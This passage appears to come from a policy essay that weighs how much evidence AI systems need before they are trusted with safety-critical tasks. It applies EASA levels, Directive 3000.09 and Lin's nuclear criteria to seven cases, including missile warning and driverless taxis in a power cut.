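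The official criteria give more weight to how much a system may do without a person. EASA bases its levels on this, from 1 for systems that assist a person to 3 for systems that act with little or no human intervention. At every level, developers have to show that their training data cover the intended operating conditions and that the model performs well on data it has not seen. People who will rely on the model's output must be able to understand it. If the system shares control with a crew, the developer also has to show that the system and crew can work together and hand over control safely.

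The American rules for autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that participants in international talks have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

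The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also requires weapons to work in realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. An official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It sets conditions for approval but doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate.

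A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the one to use. The update matters more now that the military is expanding its use of such systems. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

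### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can set stricter conditions than the military's own. On 27 February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic set a "red line" against the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons, according to Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that week that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved, but he did not rule out such weapons permanently. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Hegseth accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations.

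Amodei's reason was about evidence, so better evidence could in principle remove it. The Pentagon's reply was mainly about who has the right to decide, which a reliability test would not settle. Directive 3000.09 did not settle it either, since it allows a fully autonomous weapon that passes review. The two sides may also have meant different weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous systems.

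Anthropic accepted some military use. Computer Weekly reports that most parts of the American military use Claude daily, together with the Maven command system, and that Claude helped speed up the campaign against Iran. Anthropic's restriction on weapons therefore depended on a real difference between AI taking action and AI supporting decisions.

### Criteria for nuclear weapons

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, offers five principles in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*.

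1. People remain the most important part of nuclear command and control.
2. Governments should judge an AI system together with the country's forces, doctrine and command arrangements.
3. Governments shouldn't count on international limits on nuclear uses of AI, because inspectors could not verify them.
4. A country can reduce the risks from its own use of AI by choosing carefully where to use it.
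5. AI can sometimes strengthen human control, for example by helping to check who may have access to weapons.

The fourth principle comes with six conditions that make a use less risky: mistakes have minor consequences, companies already do something similar, people have time to review the output, there is a clear ground truth, the rest of the system works without the AI, and something can prevent the worst result if the AI fails. Lin says a use that meets more of these conditions is more likely to make sense, but that nobody can measure them all on one scale.

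The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, proposes a procedure, the fail-safe review, rather than a way to sort tasks. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Under the proposal, every nuclear state would carry out a new review covering AI. Earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement stays central, and that engineers can adequately test new technology. AI could undermine all three assumptions.

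This kind of review could find uses of AI that no list of criteria anticipated, such as a chatbot rewriting an intelligence summary before it reaches a warning officer. But the reviewers would still need criteria to decide which uses to allow.

### Seven cases in one table

An asterisk marks a verdict stated in the paper itself. The other entries apply a paper's criteria to cases it does not cover, and its authors might disagree with them. The table treats the autopilot as a learned system because a conventional one may not count as AI.

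| Case | Danielsson and Uthemann | Cummings | Goldfarb and Lindsay | Lin | EASA level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise autopilot | Suitable, apart from the consequences | Skill, so suitable | Suitable | Meets four of six conditions | 2 |
| Chip floorplanning | Suitable | Unclear: planning, but with little uncertainty | Suitable | Meets all six | 1 |
| Driverless taxi | Mostly suitable, apart from the consequences | Needs human oversight* | Suitable in ordinary traffic | Meets three | 3 |
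| Routine bank supervision | Suitable* | Mostly rules, so suitable | Suitable | Meets all six | 1 or 2 |
| Missile-warning classification | Unsuitable | Skill to detect a launch, expertise to recognise an attack | Good data on launches, none on nuclear attacks | May help combine sensor data, but could give false confidence* | 1 |
| Advice on nuclear retaliation | Unsuitable | Expertise, so leave it to people | Leave it to people | High risk* | 1 |
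| Systemic bank rescue | Could misdirect policymakers* | Expertise, so leave it to people | Leave it to people | Meets one | 1 |

Directive 3000.09 has no column because it covers weapon systems, and none of the seven cases is one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's proposal would apply only to the two nuclear cases, which would be examined with no result set in advance.

Some of the entries are debatable. The autopilot meets four of Lin's conditions because companies already use autopilots, another instrument can check the altitude, the crew can fly without the autopilot, and the autopilot can disconnect. It fails the conditions on minor consequences and time for review. The taxi fails those two and also the condition on working without the AI, because nobody on board can drive. A bank rescue meets only the condition on working without the AI, and only while the authority still employs people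 who can do the analysis themselves.

Cummings, Goldfarb and Lindsay, and Danielsson and Uthemann start from different theories, but they would all leave the decisions on a bank rescue and on retaliation to people. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three approaches rest partly on the observation that AI struggles where past examples are scarce.

### Can plentiful data outweigh catastrophic consequences?

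An autopilot has ample data, a clear objective and fixed rules, but its failure can kill hundreds of people. None of the tasks Danielsson and Uthemann rate combines ample data with severe consequences, so their ratings don't show whether AI should be used when ample data favours it but severe consequences count against it.

Counting favourable answers would be a poor way to decide whether to use a system. A system could meet five of Lin's six conditions and fail only the one about preventing the worst result. If that result were a nuclear launch, meeting the other five should not be enough to justify using the system.

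A better reading is that how much data is enough depends on the consequences of an error. Suppose a system has handled a million independent, representative cases without a dangerous error. The 3/n rule puts its failure rate below 3 in a million. If it checks a million card payments a year, that means up to three errors a year. This rate is trivial if each error freezes one customer's account, but intolerable if each could bring down a bank, in which case a million test cases would be far too few.

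On this reading, aviation requires more evidence when a failure could be catastrophic, and plentiful data does not outweigh the catastrophe. The evidence comes from design work, tests and safeguards together. Nuclear retaliation has the most severe consequences and no real cases to learn from, so it requires the most evidence even though the least is available.

### Does advice need as much evidence as action?

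In the last column of the table, advice on nuclear retaliation is at Level 1 and a driverless taxi is at Level 3. EASA also considers how serious a failure would be, so it would not conclude that the advice needs less assurance. But an organisation that looked only at a system's formal authority could easily make that mistake.

CSIS sees a similar gap in the rules for weapons. It wants the Pentagon to treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Otherwise, software could find, rank and recommend targets without counting as part of an autonomous weapon, as long as a person approved each strike. An article on CSIS's nuclear policy site predicts that machine analysis and human decisions will become increasingly hard to separate.

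In the extreme version Lin describes, an AI system could process all the satellite and radar data and send the national leader a confident recommendation. A person would still be in the loop but would know only what the system had reported. The Nuclear Threat Initiative adds that AI may speed up events until leaders have to rely on it to keep up.

An AI system that advises people can need less evidence than one that acts alone, but only to the extent that people catch its errors. A system that acts alone needs about 30,000 trials without a harmful error to show that it meets a limit of one such error in 10,000 cases. An advisory system needs about 3,000 if tests show that users catch 90 per cent of its errors, but it also needs about 30,000 if users accept whatever it says.

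Nobody can test a system that advises on retaliation, or its users, in this way, so there is no basis for holding it to a lower standard than a system that acts on its own. Anthropic's distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons is more defensible when a planner spends hours examining a target, but it has little justification when people approve hundreds of targets a day without looking at them.

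### Does checking the output make data unnecessary?

Criteria that begin with data fit chip floorplanning poorly. An AI system may produce a layout unlike any in its training set, and its past record would then be weak evidence about the result. That doesn't matter much for safety, because sign-off checks the layout itself. Cummings's ranking has a similar problem, since it classes planning towards a goal as a knowledge task even when a computer can check every relevant feature of the plan. Lin's conditions fit the case best because they cover ground truth and time for review.

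Data still affect how useful the system is. A floorplanner with little training would be safe, but it might need a hundred attempts to produce one good layout, in which case it would not be worth buying.

Checks on software are less complete. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, effective 8 September 2026, that requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified input and to review it as rigorously as human-written code. A person must approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security.

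This is a sensible use of checking, but reviewers can miss subtle bugs, so the Pentagon also needs data on how many they catch. When a check is incomplete, evidence is still needed, partly about the AI and partly about the people or tools that check its work.

A check also has to finish before anyone acts, so finding out afterward whether a missile warning was real does not help with the decision.

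### Missile-warning classification

Testers can measure how well a classifier recognises launches, but the system exists to recognise a nuclear attack, and that part of the task is untested.

Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic simulation supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would produce. But this depends on where the AI gets its data. A system that read only the warning displays would probably have made the mistake, while one that also checked the satellites directly, as the officers did, might have detected that the satellite data didn't match the displays.

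How errors combine also matters. Suppose that decoys and unfamiliar flight paths make a classifier miss 30 per cent of missiles in a real attack, far more than in any peacetime test. If the attack involves 200 missiles and the errors are independent, the system will still report about 140, enough to make clear that a large attack is under way. With only two missiles, it has a 9 per cent chance of missing both. If the enemy jams the one satellite the system depends on, it may miss all 200. A single accuracy figure from peacetime would not distinguish these situations.

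Lin's second principle, on the country's wider nuclear forces, is more useful here than any of the software tests. A false warning can start a war within minutes if a country plans to launch its land-based missiles before an attack can destroy them. The same classifier with the same error rate would be much less dangerous in a country that keeps most of its weapons on submarines that would survive an attack, because its leaders could wait to see whether anything explodes. Lin notes that giving up vulnerable silo-based missiles would reduce the danger from false warnings, but he takes no position on whether to do so.

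The most defensible use is therefore narrow. The AI could detect and track objects and show officers which sensor each detection came from, without assessing whether the country is under attack. Officers would also have to keep practising with the sensor data themselves because, as War on the Rocks points out, supervision is of little use if the supervisors cannot recognise a wrong answer.

Under this arrangement, officers would get less help with the hardest part of the task when they had the least time. Someone who thinks tired officers are the weakest part of the system could reasonably object, but would have to explain how anyone could know that the AI's verdict was better.

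### A driverless taxi in a city-wide emergency

The evidence for driverless taxis comes almost entirely from ordinary days. In an earthquake, a wildfire or a long power cut, traffic lights fail, police officers wave cars through red lights, and people drive on the wrong side of the road to escape. Driving then moves from what Cummings calls skill and rules to expertise. It also involves what Goldfarb and Lindsay describe as poor data and unclear judgement, because someone has to decide whether to drive a passenger through smoke or wait for instructions.

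A mild case of this occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a large power cut disabled traffic lights. Some Waymo cars stopped in the road and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said afterwards that its cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop and had driven through more than 7,000 such intersections that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the responses were delayed.

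A sudden rise in requests can overwhelm a remote help team. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car asks for help once every five hours, and each request takes three minutes. Ten staff can just keep up. If a power cut makes every car ask once every ten minutes, the company needs 300 staff. A test with one car and one staff member would not reveal this problem.

Stopping is also a much worse fallback for a fleet than for a single car, because a common-cause failure can stop hundreds of taxis at once, blocking fire engines or an evacuation route. Adding more cars to the fleet makes such a failure worse.

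A city can still approve the taxis for ordinary conditions and set separate requirements for emergencies, such as a limit on how long a stopped car may block a road and a way for firefighters to move it. The operator can also take its cars off the streets when a storm or fire approaches, whereas a missile-warning system has to keep running when a crisis begins.

A city can test some of these requirements, too. It could switch off the traffic lights in one district at night, send in a large fleet of cars without passengers, and count how many get stuck and how long it takes to clear them. The exercise would not reproduce the panic of a real evacuation, but it would reveal a shortage of remote staff in advance.
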